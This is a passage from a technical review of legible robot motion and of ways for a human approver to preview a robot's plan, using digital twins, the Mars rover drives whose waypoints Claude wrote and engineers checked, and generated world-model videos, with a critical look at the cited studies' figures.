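HERB was the exception on predictability, since people found its legible path at least as expected as its straight one. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, each gave a different answer. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to avoid the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third expected a grasp from above. People may not expect an unfamiliar machine to move in a straight line, even though that is a reasonable guess for a dot.

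The team then varied the trust region for the moving dot. Among 297 participants, legibility rose until β reached 40 and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path and had to name the goal. They were more confident with β at 40 than with the straight path or with β at 320. At 320, they were also significantly more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither goal, an answer the formula doesn't allow for.

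Legible motion has also helped people in tasks other than guessing the robot's goal. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had people work with a robot on a physical task and found that legible motion made collaboration more fluent than predictable motion did. Motion planned without regard to the observer could harm coordination.

A mobile robot can recalculate a legible route as it drives. *Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) demonstrates this with a simulated waiter robot. The planner predicts the route that observers would expect the robot to take to each possible customer, then favours motion that resembles the route to the right customer and differs from the others. It counts only the parts of the route that the customer can see. In a study, 132 people watched video clips of the robot and guessed which of two customers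 it was approaching. The legible planner scored between 0.75 and 0.85 on a weighted measure of correct answers, against 0.5 to 0.6 for an ordinary planner. The whole advantage came in the first half of the route, and the two planners did equally well between 50% and 75% of the way along.

### Clutter and viewing angle

Most of these scenes contained only two possible goals, while most kitchen counters hold more. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) had 40 people watch real Baxter robots reach for one of five evenly spaced objects or one of 20 objects crowded together. The robot stopped partway, and participants ranked the objects they thought it might be reaching for. Their guesses were significantly further from the true target in the crowded scene.

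One study introduced a new legible planner and compared it with an older one. The older planner keeps the gripper high until it is above the target and then lowers it. The new one treats the target as attracting the gripper and every other object as repelling it, so the arm steers around the objects it isn't going to pick up. With five objects, the two planners did about equally well. With 20, the new planner did significantly better, although people were still unsure of the target after the first part of the movement. A planner's success with a few well-spaced objects is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a full counter. Many participants also found the new planner's sharp turns confusing and asked for smoother motion or straight lines.

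The formulas are also imperfect measures of what people see. In *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022), 640 people watched parts of eight hand-designed movements by a robot arm and guessed the target. The researchers compared the share of correct guesses with the scores from ten legibility formulas. The correlations were mostly around 0.5 in size, and several had the wrong sign because those formulas penalised long paths. For the other formulas, even 0.5 may overstate the agreement, because the clips covered between a quarter and the whole of each movement, and people guess better when they have seen more of it.

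In a second test, 102 people watched two simulated movements from one of three angles. The angle affected how often they guessed correctly, so the same arm movement could look legible to someone at the sink and ambiguous to someone at the door. Most of the formulas don't account for viewing angle. Dragan and Srinivasa's score ranked the two movements in the wrong order, though two movements are too few to discredit the formula.

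### Legible motion and human corrections

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether legible motion helps people supervise a robot. Sixty participants watched an arm put 64 coloured shapes into holes of the same colours. If they thought it was going wrong, they took hold of it and guided it to the right hole. Each participant saw only one kind of motion, either legible, predictable or deliberately misleading. Without correction, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half the participants and in 25% for the rest.

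The kind of motion made no significant difference to how many failures participants let through or how many good placements they interrupted. Legible motion ought to have helped, because the participants knew which hole was correct but not which one the robot had chosen.

With only ten people in each of the six conditions, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The task may also have limited how much legible motion could help. Half of the failures were near misses, in which the robot put the shape down close to the correct hole, and motion that distinguishes one hole from another doesn't reveal a near miss. With both legible and predictable motion, people also stepped in late, on average when only 4 to 16% of the path was left. By then, the arm's position would have revealed the goal anyway.

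The robot's past competence affected people's corrections, but the direction of the effect is unclear. Wang and colleagues report that people missed 11.3% of the less competent robot's failures and interrupted 2.0% of its good placements. With the more competent robot, they missed 2.8% of failures and interrupted 9.8% of good placements. Wang and colleagues suggest that people give a less competent robot the benefit of the doubt and hold a more competent one to a higher standard.

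These rates conflict with another figure in the same paper. The less competent robot was due to fail in 48 of 64 trials. If people missed 11.3% of those failures, about a quarter of the trials they left alone would have been failures, but the paper gives 4.1%. The figures fit together much better if the labels of the two robots are swapped. People would then have trusted the competent robot too much, as the researchers originally expected. The result for legibility is the same under either reading.

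### Steering a diffusion policy towards legible motion

The planners above calculate a legible path directly. With a diffusion policy, engineers have to influence either the demonstrations or how the policy removes noise. Legibility Diffuser, a 2024 method by Bronars, Cheng and Xu, adds a term during noise removal that pushes the path away from the object the robot is not going to pick up. Engineers set the strength of this push by hand, and the push applies even when the goal is already obvious.

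In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) make legibility adjustable. They generate a varied set of curved paths and score each by how much closer it stays to the true goal than to the alternatives, giving early points the most weight. They then rank the paths and convert the ranks to a scale from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible). One diffusion model learns to generate a coarse path at a requested legibility level, and a second turns that path into robot actions.

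In a simulated 3D task with two blocks, Shi and colleagues set the level to 1 and measured how far the gripper stayed from the wrong block. For one of the two targets, their method scored 3.88, Legibility Diffuser 3.85 and an ordinary diffusion policy 3.05. The most legible demonstrations scored 3.94. All three methods reached the right block every time.

Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, have a robot exaggerate its motion only when the scene is ambiguous. They train a diffusion policy on 200 demonstrations and then freeze it. Two small networks learn to adjust the policy, one from the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other from the most efficient fifth. Each network rescales and shifts the numbers in the policy's middle layer, which changes the style of the path without retraining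 the policy. To choose between the networks, the software draws an ellipse from the robot towards its goal. If another object lies inside the ellipse, the software treats the scene as ambiguous and uses the legible style.

The table gives average scores for a simulated arm reaching for one of two blocks. Detachment measures how far the path stays from the wrong block, and efficiency rises as the path gets shorter. On both scales, 0 is the lowest value among the demonstrations and 1 is the highest.

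| | Ambiguous: detachment | Ambiguous: efficiency | Clear: detachment | Clear: efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion policy | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Jacquet Crétides and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

The new method trades some detachment for a much shorter path in ambiguous scenes, and it is the most efficient of the three in clear scenes. Every method reached the right goal more than 98% of the time. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues also ran the new method on a real arm. Computing a motion took an average of five seconds, which is about as long as the unmodified policy took and far too slow for a robot that has to choose new actions every half second.

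In these two studies, both teams scored the motion only with formulas and left tests with people to future work. Such formulas tracked people's guesses only loosely in Wallkotter and colleagues' tests, so the scores are modest evidence that people would read the motion better. The highest detachment scores are especially doubtful. When a simulated mobile robot had to drive to one of two nearby goals, Legibility Diffuser scored 0.85 for detachment but only 0.02 for efficiency, meaning its routes were about as long as the longest demonstration. People watching such a detour might decide, as they did with the moving dot, that the robot was heading for neither goal.

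### What legible motion leaves uncertain

Suppose a learned policy has moved the gripper to the exaggerated midway point in the example, and the observer now believes with probability 0.84 that the robot is reaching for the cup. The policy draws its next action chunk from its own distribution, π(A | O), which isn't part of the legibility formula. If the policy would have chosen the rim grasp half the time and the side grasp half the time before the wide swing, it may still do so afterward.

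The formula can treat each grasp as a separate goal, but this doesn't help much here because both grasps end at the cup. In this flat example they are equally far from the gripper at every point, so each gets a probability of 0.42, and swinging sideways can't show which one the arm will use. An arm that rose early to come down on the rim would reveal its grasp sooner, but only if later chunks kept the same grasp.

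The model also assumes that the robot has one goal from start to finish. A policy that replans several times a second can set off clearly towards the cup and then turn to the jar. Pagliarani and colleagues also warn that abrupt replanning or jitter can violate people's expectations even when the goal is legible. A clear start might even do harm if the goal then changes, because a supervisor who feels sure of the goal has less reason to keep watching. The diffusion methods above avoid most of this problem by giving the policy its goal as an input. A VLA has to work out from an instruction and a camera image which object is the cup, and it can get that wrong even if it moves legibly.

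Steering a policy can make its sampled paths more alike, so one path would better predict the next. In Jacquet Crétides and colleagues' driving task, when the goal was clear, the spread in detachment scores across runs fell from 0.16 with the ordinary policy to 0.01 with theirs. But their method had switched to its efficient style in those scenes, so the more consistent paths were the predictable ones. When a robot arm used the legible style to reach for a block in ambiguous scenes, the spread rose from 0.06 to 0.10.

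## Running the plan in a digital twin first

A path drawn over the counter shows where the arm will go, but not what will happen to the cup. If the gripper closes a centimetre too high, the cup may tilt or slip out, and the drawn path will look the same as if the grip were sound. A digital twin adds simulated physics, so the approver can watch the arm lift the cup, carry it and let go. It can also render the camera images that a learned policy needs at each query, so the policy can run through the whole job before the real arm moves.

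### From a phone video to a simulated run

Before a plan can be run in a digital twin, someone has to copy the scene. *TwinRL* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a one-minute phone video. Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs fitted to the video frames, rebuilds the workspace in about ten minutes. Another tool models each movable object in about five seconds, and aligning the copy with the real robot takes three more minutes.

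A digital twin can look right and still be inaccurate. In *Agentic RSR* (2026), an AI agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt 18 scenes from video. All 18 passed a visual check within five rounds of corrections, but depth was off by an average of 8 cm across four camera views. The error at any one object may be smaller or larger, but even a 2 cm error would matter if a robot had to move a cup past a wine glass with only 2 cm between them.

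Next, the simulated robot has to behave like the real one. In *JoyAI-Sim*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) match a simulated two-armed household robot to its physical counterpart. The simulated robot has the same joints and camera calibration, and it starts from the pose measured by the real robot's joint sensors. Engineers tune the stiffness and damping of its joints so that it reaches and settles more like the real robot. Both robots accept the same commands.

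Contact is harder to match because a camera can't measure friction directly. In *Recova* (2026), a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) replays a recorded movement of the real arm in the twin. It then adjusts the objects' positions and contact settings until the replay matches the real camera views.

The simulator can now run the job in small steps. If x_k is the state of the arm and objects at step k, and u_k is the command to the robot, the next state is

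x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k; θ),

where θ stands for the masses, friction coefficients and other physical settings. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, computes 240 of these steps a second and takes 30 actions a second from the policy, so each action lasts for eight steps. A learned policy chooses its commands from images of the simulated scene, so an error in the cup's position changes the image and may change what the arm does next. This feedback can also correct small errors. The cup may reach the shelf in both worlds, by different paths.

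The approver can then watch the run and, in some systems, edit the plan. *SHRIMP* (2026) describes an interface for a two-armed tabletop robot. The user copies the real objects into the twin, and the software generates a plan that she can run and then step through. She can reorder the steps, change their settings or describe the task again in words before sending the plan to the real robot. Because the twin simulates physics, she can check whether a bowl dropped at the edge of a bin lands inside or falls off. In *A Programmable Optics Cloud Laboratory* (2026), users inspect a robot's motions in a twin before requesting them on the real equipment, which still runs its own checks.

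Once a workflow has succeeded in simulation, *MATTERIX* (2026), a system for automating chemistry experiments, lets the real robot either run it without the twin or follow the twin step by step. When following the twin, the arm gives slightly on contact to absorb small mismatches and stops if the force passes a set limit.

Some digital twins are not updated when the original changes. The factory in *A Deployment Case Study in Robotic Apparel Automation* (2026) used its twin only before production, to plan the layout and test the timing. An approver with a twin like that would see the wine glass where it stood when somebody filmed the shelf, even if it has moved since.

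### Phantom robots and radio delay

Signal delay gave space engineers a reason to build such previews decades ago. Kim, Schenker and Bejczy, in *Graphics Simulation and Training Aids for Advanced Teleoperation*, expected a round-trip delay of two to eight seconds between a ground station and a robot in low Earth orbit. People struggle to steer a remote arm once the delay passes one second. The best-known remedy was to move the arm a little, wait for the picture and move it again.

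*The phantom robot* (Bejczy, Kim and Venema, 1990) describes a display that overlaid a computer-drawn arm on the delayed camera view. This phantom arm responded to the operator's controls at once, and the real arm followed when the signal arrived. In a simple tapping task, the display helped significantly while the arm was moving freely. The researchers thought general 3D tasks would need a second view or a stereo display.

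The phantom showed the operator a predicted motion, but she couldn't approve it first because her commands had already been sent. Kim and colleagues made preview a separate mode, in which the operator rehearsed on the graphics while the real arm stayed still. She could record the rehearsal and send it afterwards. They suggested sending recorded motions only where the arm moved through free space. Where it had to touch something, they thought manual control might be better, because they couldn't calibrate their model of the workspace accurately enough.

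In May 1993, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory tried the technique while acting as the ground station for a mock satellite repair 2,500 miles away, according to *Demonstration of a High-Fidelity Predictive Preview Display Technique for Telerobotic Servicing In-Space* (1993).

### Claude's two drives on Mars

A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach a Mars rover, so nobody can steer it in real time. JPL's rover drivers plan a route, send it and find out later how it went. They mark the route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, which are fixed locations where the rover starts following new instructions. A bad route can end a mission. In 2009, the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap and never got out.

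On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 metres and then 246 metres using waypoints written by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), these were the first AI-planned drives on another world. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how JPL's engineers gave Claude data and guidance from years of driving the rover. Claude analysed orbital images, joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that JPL developed for an earlier rover mission.

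The engineers then ran the commands through JPL's digital twin of the rover, checking more than 500,000 telemetry variables to make sure the commands would work with the rover's flight software. They also used the simulation to project the rover's positions and check for hazards along the way. JPL's *Mars 2020 RSVP (Robot Sequencing and Visualization Platform)* (2025) describes one of the lab's regular planning tools, SSim, which runs the flight software itself in a simulated reconstruction of the Martian terrain. Running the same software in the simulation and on the rover removes one source of divergence between them, though the simulated terrain may still differ from the real terrain.

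The engineers also made small changes. Ground-level photographs, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers divided the route there more precisely than Claude had. They also set the opening stretch of the second drive themselves, using the rover's images. JPL's announcement that the AI created a route "without the input of human route planners" is therefore a little too strong.

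NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows the planned and actual routes of the second drive on one orbital image. Magenta lines mark where the wheels would have gone if the rover had followed the waypoints, and orange lines mark where they went. The two routes can differ because the rover's self-driving software steers around obstacles between waypoints. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* animates the paths this software was evaluating from moment to moment, which helps the drivers understand its choices afterwards.

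JPL approved the waypoints and commands in advance and left the exact path between waypoints to the rover. It also set "keep-in zones", areas of the map that the self-driving software's route must stay inside. Like the safety zones that a headset can draw, these let the route vary within limits the engineers had agreed to. An approver knows more clearly what they are agreeing to with such zones than after watching one simulated run of a learned policy, which doesn't show how far the real run may depart from it.

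The map doesn't test the twin's accuracy, because the magenta lines show the path through the waypoints rather than the twin's forecast of how the rover would steer. NASA's description also gives no figure for the gap between the two routes. Wheel slip is another source of uncertainty. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) points out that Perseverance's navigation system evaluates paths by the shape of the ground, which doesn't fully predict how the wheels will behave.

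### Average success and single runs

Most tests of digital twins ask whether the policies that do well in simulation also do well in reality. An approver needs a forecast of the next run, which is harder. Suppose a policy gets the cup onto the shelf half the time in the twin and half the time in the kitchen, and the outcomes are unrelated. The twin gives exactly the right average but matches the real outcome only half the time. If the success rates are p in the twin and q in reality, unrelated runs agree with probability

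pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

When both rates are 90%, this comes to 82%. High agreement may therefore mean only that the policy nearly always succeeds.

Hickok's study allows both comparisons. It uses the SO-101, a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150, and a digital twin with 138 household objects. The arm had to put objects in a bin, place one object next to another or between two others, or move an object in a given direction.

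Hickok ran five systems in the twin and on the real arm, keeping each system's weights the same in both. Four were VLAs, fine-tuned only on simulated demonstrations. The fifth was an agent that combined OpenAI's language model GPT-6.1 Sol with one of those VLAs, Galaxea 0.5, which did the grasping. Each system attempted the same 45 layouts, once in the twin and once on the real arm. To match the layouts, Hickok projected the outlines of the simulated objects into the real overhead camera's view and placed the real objects to fit them.

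The last two columns of the table follow from Hickok's counts.

| System | Success in twin | Success on real arm | Same outcome | Same outcome if runs were unrelated | Real successes after a success in the twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 76% | 60% | 28 of 38 (74%) |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 64% | 51% | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 56% | 47% | 8 of 25 (32%) |
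| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 64% | 51% | 7 of 22 (32%) |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 24% | 16% | 91% | 68% | 7 of 11 (64%) |

The twin ranked the five systems in the same order as the real arm did, although it overestimated every success rate by 9 to 31 percentage points. It was much less reliable at predicting single runs. Across all 225 pairs, the real arm failed in 89 of the 99 runs that failed in the twin, but succeeded in only 69 of the 126 that succeeded there. An approver would have had good reason to refuse a motion that failed in simulation. If she had approved every motion that succeeded there, the real arm would have failed 45% of the time.

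For the first four systems in the table, the chance of a real success after a success in the twin was only 8 to 14 percentage points above the system's usual rate. The increase was much larger for MolmoAct2-SO101, but it was based on 11 simulated successes. The approver would have learned more from knowing which system was driving the arm than from the twin's result.

Some of this error was avoidable. The twin copied Hickok's original set-up, while the real arm worked in a new environment, and some simulated objects had the wrong size or weight. Because each system attempted each layout only once in the twin and once in reality, errors in the simulation also can't be distinguished from randomness in the policy. But the results may make the twin look like a better preview than it was, because they compare only success and failure. If the arm grasped an object from above in the twin and from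 the side in reality, and succeeded both times, that would still count as agreement.

The same paper reports a much weaker correlation between individual episodes, but from a different kind of experiment. Hickok trained one version of a VLA called GR00T N1.6 on real demonstrations and another on simulated ones. The first ran on the real arm and the second in the twin, for 906 episodes matched by task, instruction and objects. Across 15 combinations of task and object type, their success rates had a correlation of 0.86. Matched episodes ended the same way 66% of the time. In the 56 episodes with four objects to put in a bin, the correlation between the numbers of objects binned was only 0.35. Because the two policies were different and the objects were not in identical positions, the 0.35 doesn't measure how well a twin forecasts one policy's run.

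To keep the policy's choices from affecting the comparison, Liu and colleagues recorded the commands from 100 real runs of a desk-tidying task and replayed them in the twin. In about 90% of the replays, the objects ended up in the same target locations as in the real run. This is close to previewing a fixed plan, except that the real run came first. When the policies chose their own actions, the researchers compared only success rates. Versions of a policy that did better in the twin generally did better on the real robot, with a correlation of 0.89, or 0.78 when comparing ranks.

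Xu and colleagues compared success rates by location, a level of detail between an overall average and a single run. They divided a workspace into a grid and had one policy insert a hexagonal block five times from each square, both in the twin and on the real robot. The squares ranked largely the same from easy to hard in both, although the success rates could differ. An approver could use such a map to see that the cup is in a difficult spot. But if the policy succeeds from there three times in five, she can't tell from the map whether the next attempt will succeed.

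These results also depend on how carefully engineers build the twin. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) compared two reconstructions, using two policies and five tasks. One had accurately scaled objects and physical properties that the team set deliberately, while the other came from a default open-source process. The careful version's scores differed from the real robot's by an average of 7.0 percentage points and had a correlation of 0.90 with them, compared with 17.5 points and 0.51 for the default version. The two versions differed in shape, scale, physics and background, so the comparison can't show which mattered most.

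Good agreement between simulation and reality in one set-up may not carry over to another. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared 11,800 simulated runs with 1,115 real ones. Hickok reports that it found only weak agreement between rankings from SIMPLER, a well-known simulator for testing robot policies, and rankings from the real robot.

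### Friction, soft objects and camera images

In Hickok's tests, the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the arm could knock it out of place more easily. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones. Weighing the bin would have revealed the mismatch, but friction is harder to measure and can change the outcome just as much.

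Suppose the cup brushes the wine glass at a height h of 15 cm, and the base of the glass has a radius r of 3.5 cm. The glass slides when the push exceeds μmg and tips when the push exceeds mgr/h, where m is the mass of the glass, g the acceleration due to gravity and μ the coefficient of friction. The push reaches the lower threshold first, so the glass slides if μ is below r/h, which is about 0.23, and tips if μ is above it. If μ is set to 0.2 in the twin but is really 0.3, the twin would show the glass sliding along the shelf when the real glass falls over.

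Xu and colleagues' twin sets the position of a held object frame by frame, without calculating such forces, and uses simplified shapes to prevent collisions. This makes the twin quick to build, but a preview made this way couldn't show the cup slipping out of the gripper.

Soft objects are difficult for another reason. Every object in Hickok's twin is rigid, so a paper cup would keep its shape however hard the gripper squeezed, and a folded tea towel under the cup would behave like a solid block.

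The twin also leaves out anything the reconstruction missed. If the jar hid a spoon during filming, the simulated arm can sweep through the spoon's position without touching anything. More simulated runs won't reveal the spoon, because it's missing from all of them. The approver may spot it by looking at the real counter, much as JPL's engineers used ground-level photographs to check a route planned from orbital images.

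Even if the twin's shapes and physics are right, its rendered images may lead the policy to act differently than it would on the real robot. Hickok tested policies in the twin with backgrounds and robot colours that were not in their training data. Galaxea 0.5 succeeded 57% of the time, the same as its overall rate. Another policy, LaWAM, succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 39% overall. The layouts also differed, so the change in appearance may not explain the whole drop. A policy this sensitive could choose a different grasp from a rendered image of the kitchen than from the real camera's image. World models, which generate such images themselves, are an alternative to building and rendering the scene by hand.

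## Generated video as a preview

A world model learns from recorded video how scenes change, then generates new frames from a camera image of the present scene. It doesn't need a scan of the kitchen or friction settings. The approver could watch a short video of her own robot lifting her cup, including soft objects and liquids that are hard to simulate. But the video can show physically impossible events, and it can differ from the robot's actual motion.

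### Two ways to make the video

An action-conditioned world model takes the robot's actions as an input. Given the observations O and a sequence of actions A, it samples a video V from

p(V | O, A).

Engineers can preview a whole job by connecting this model to a policy. The policy proposes an action chunk from the real camera image, the world model generates the frames it predicts will follow, and the policy uses those frames as its next observations. The world model replaces a digital twin, and the main risk is that it predicts the consequences of the actions incorrectly.

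The other design starts from an instruction ℓ, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and generates a video of the robot doing it. An inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the actions connecting one video frame to a later one, then works out how the robot should move. Some models produce the video and the actions together. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EVO-WAM*, describe these as world action models, which sample both from

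p(V, A | O, ℓ).

In this design the motors receive only A, so the robot's motion can differ from the video. If the video shows the gripper closing around the cup but the actions close it a centimetre to the left, the robot will miss the cup. An approver might still reasonably treat the video as the robot's plan, because it helps to determine the motion.

### The 1X World Model

1X (2026), which makes a humanoid home robot called NEO, generates the video first. Its engineers started with a 14-billion-parameter video generator trained on web video, then trained it further on 900 hours of first-person video of people and 70 hours of NEO. They trained the inverse dynamics model separately on 400 hours of robot data, including random movements, so that the model could recover NEO's motion whatever the robot was doing.

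The system takes 11 seconds to generate five seconds of video and one more second to extract the actions. Because it extracts all the actions before NEO starts moving, an approver would have time to watch the video and refuse, and a new sample could not replace the approved motion halfway through. But NEO can't respond to anything that happens during the five seconds of motion. A 20-second cup job would need four clips and about 48 seconds of computing. For the approver to see the whole job in advance, the last three clips would have to start from generated images.

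Watching the videos did help predict failure. When the instruction was to pull out a tissue, the model sometimes showed NEO picking up the whole box, and 1X found that the robot succeeded close to 0% of the time when the video contained such an obvious mistake. When the engineers then generated eight videos for each attempt and had the robot execute the best one, success at pulling a tissue rose from 30% to 45%.

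These figures allow a rough estimate of what an approver would gain. Suppose bad videos never lead to success and the best of eight is nearly always good. A good video then leads to success about 45% of the time, and about two thirds of all videos must be good, since 0.67 × 0.45 ≈ 0.30. An approver who rejected the bad third would avoid many failures, but more than half of the attempts she accepted would still fail.

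1X says a good-looking video can mislead in two ways. Some videos overstate the chance of success. Others get depth wrong, so NEO's hand stops short of the object or overshoots it, although the video shows it arriving. 1X links the depth errors to pretraining on single-camera video. An approver watching on a flat screen would struggle to spot them. 1X says its generated and real videos generally align well, but its evidence is mainly side-by-side clips.

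### Replaying real actions in a world model

A fairer test gives a world model the first image and the recorded actions from a real run, then compares its video with what really happened. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded 335 episodes to test world models this way. They show robots and human hands picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening drawers. People controlled the motion in 275 episodes, and a π0.5 policy controlled it in the other 60. The human-controlled episodes lasted about two minutes and contained several attempts, of which about 40% failed.

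For the outcome score, a vision-language model checked the last frame of each attempt against statements about the real result, such as whether the gripper was holding the cup. For the position score, software measured how close the arm and objects stayed to their real positions in the image. In a separate study, 119 participants' preferences between pairs of videos agreed with the scores 88 to 93% of the time.

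The table gives results for five models on the AgiBot G2, a two-armed robot controlled by people. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| World model | Outcome, first 30 s | Outcome, whole episode | Position, first 30 s | Position, whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73 | 60 | 81 | 73 |
| IRASim | 56 | 42 | 54 | 38 |
| DreamDojo | 53 | 38 | 54 | 18 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53 | 33 | 67 | 25 |
| Ctrl-World | 51 | 38 | 57 | 29 |

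Four of the five models got only slightly more than half of the outcome checks right in the first 30 seconds, and all five did worse over the whole episode. Errors build up because each new stretch of video starts from frames the model generated. A short preview is therefore more reliable than a long one. GE-Sim 2.0's overall score was 86 for the first ten seconds and 63 for two minutes.

GE-Sim 2.0's large lead warrants some caution. The model's developers had pretrained it on the AgiBot G1, a similar robot, and Liliang Chen worked on both the model and the benchmark. On a different robot, its overall lead over the next best model shrank from 19.9 points to 6.8.

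Every model placed the arm more accurately than the objects, which is the most important result for an approver. In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm's position but 45.4 for the objects, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. In one example, the generated arm followed the real one closely, but a drawer stayed open in the video after the real robot had closed it. An ordinary motion display can already draw the arm from its joint angles. Video adds the behaviour of the cup, the glass and the tea towel, which current models get wrong most often.

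### Actions unlike the demonstrations

A preview is most useful when the robot is about to do something unusual, such as when its policy is drifting towards a mistake or the approver has edited the path and wants to see the effect. The world model then has to predict the result of actions that differ from those in its training demonstrations.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, built a test for this problem called WorldEcho, with 1,750 action sequences across 50 simulated tasks. The sequences include expert demonstrations, demonstrations applied to a different starting scene, slightly altered demonstrations, actions from a learned policy, and actions sampled freely from the movements the robot can make. The researchers ran each sequence in a physics simulator to find its true result.

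They then checked whether the arm in each generated video moved smoothly and stayed in one piece. An inverse dynamics model recovered the gripper's path from the video, and the software compared it with the path in the simulator. On videos rendered by the simulator, this method located the gripper to within 3.3 mm on average, which is accurate enough to find errors of a few centimetres.

Six world models trained only on expert demonstrations all did worse on the unfamiliar actions. The average path error rose by 10 to 35 mm, and the share of visually broken videos rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. The path error includes rotation as well as distance, but an increase of this size could hide a collision if the cup should clear the wine glass by only 20 mm.

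Training on a wider range of actions reduced the error in all six models. Chen and colleagues further improved their own model, WorldSync, by training it on pairs of different actions from the same scene, which taught it how the future should change with the action. WorldSync had the lowest error on the combined measure, but a version of Cosmos-Predict2.5 followed the gripper's path more closely when broken videos weren't penalized. Since WorldEcho tracks the gripper and uses a simulator as its reference, good results on it don't establish that a model will predict what happens to real objects.

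### Why a failed grasp can look successful

Robot training data consist mostly of successes, because operators redo failed demonstrations and engineers often remove the failures that remain. A world model trained on such data learns from many videos in which a gripper closes near a cup and the cup then rises, but few in which the gripper closes one centimetre too far to the side and misses.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call the result optimism bias and define it as the probability that a model shows success when the actions would really cause failure. They suggest that the model in effect multiplies two factors:

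p(V | O, A) ∝ p_prior(V | O) · p_residual(V | O, A).

The first factor reflects what usually follows from the starting image, and the second reflects the particular actions. If the first is strong enough, it outweighs the second.

Suppose 95% of the grasps in the training data succeed, so the odds of success are 19 to 1. The robot is about to close its gripper slightly off-centre, which multiplies the odds of failure by five. The odds of success are now 19 to 5, so the model still shows success 79% of the time. If 20% of the training grasps had failed, the odds would be 4 to 5 and the model would show success 44% of the time.

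To measure the bias, Yang and colleagues altered successful actions in six ways that should cause failure, such as gripping too weakly, letting go too early or moving past the object. They tested 12 model versions. The six that took motor commands as input showed the failure in only 13 to 49% of cases. Models that took text instructions did better, at 31 to 87%, but the text described the failure, so their test was different and probably easier.

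Further training made the problem worse in one case. After training on demonstrations from a humanoid robot, DreamDojo's smaller version completed 92% of ordinary tasks in its videos, up from 14%, but the share of failures it showed correctly fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. The larger version improved from 18% to 92% on ordinary tasks and still showed 12.8% of failures correctly. Most of the published failure scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests that each model was tested on about 39 cases, so small differences between models mean little.

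A preview with a bias this strong has little value as a warning. For example, suppose a policy succeeds 60% of the time, and a world model correctly shows every success but also shows 77% of failures as successes. If the approver sees a successful video, the chance of real success is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.77) ≈ 0.66, only six percentage points higher than before she watched it.

### Training a model to show failures

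Collecting real failures is slow and can damage equipment. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead changed recorded movements so that the gripper finished in a different place, then generated videos of the altered actions. There was no real video to compare them with, but people could still notice when a cup rose without being held.

The team collected human judgements on 44,900 generated videos and used them to train a second model to detect faults. They then trained the world model further, giving it higher rewards for videos with fewer detected faults. They also rewarded it for matching real recordings where these existed, which discouraged it from producing videos that had few visible faults but did not match the robot's actions.

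Three people then judged each model's videos of 160 altered movements. The table shows the share of videos in which at least two of the three saw a fault, either in an object itself, such as a cup vanishing, or in its interaction with the robot.

| World model | Object faults | Interaction faults |
|---|---|---|
| Genie Envisioner | 43.75% | 54.38% |
| EnerVerse-AC | 49.38% | 48.12% |
| DreamDojo | 12.50% | 16.25% |
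| GE-Sim 2.0 | 3.75% | 7.50% |
| DreamTrue before reward training | 31.88% | 48.12% |
| DreamTrue after reward training | 3.12% | 6.25% |

Reward training reduced the number of DreamTrue videos with interaction faults from 77 to 10. The final model had only two fewer faulty videos than GE-Sim 2.0, so the test doesn't clearly separate them. DreamTrue followed the altered actions more closely, scoring 0.88 against 0.78 for GE-Sim 2.0 (higher is better). DreamDojo scored only 0.64, which shows why a low fault rate is not enough, since an arm that fails to reach the cup in the video can't produce an obviously wrong grasp.

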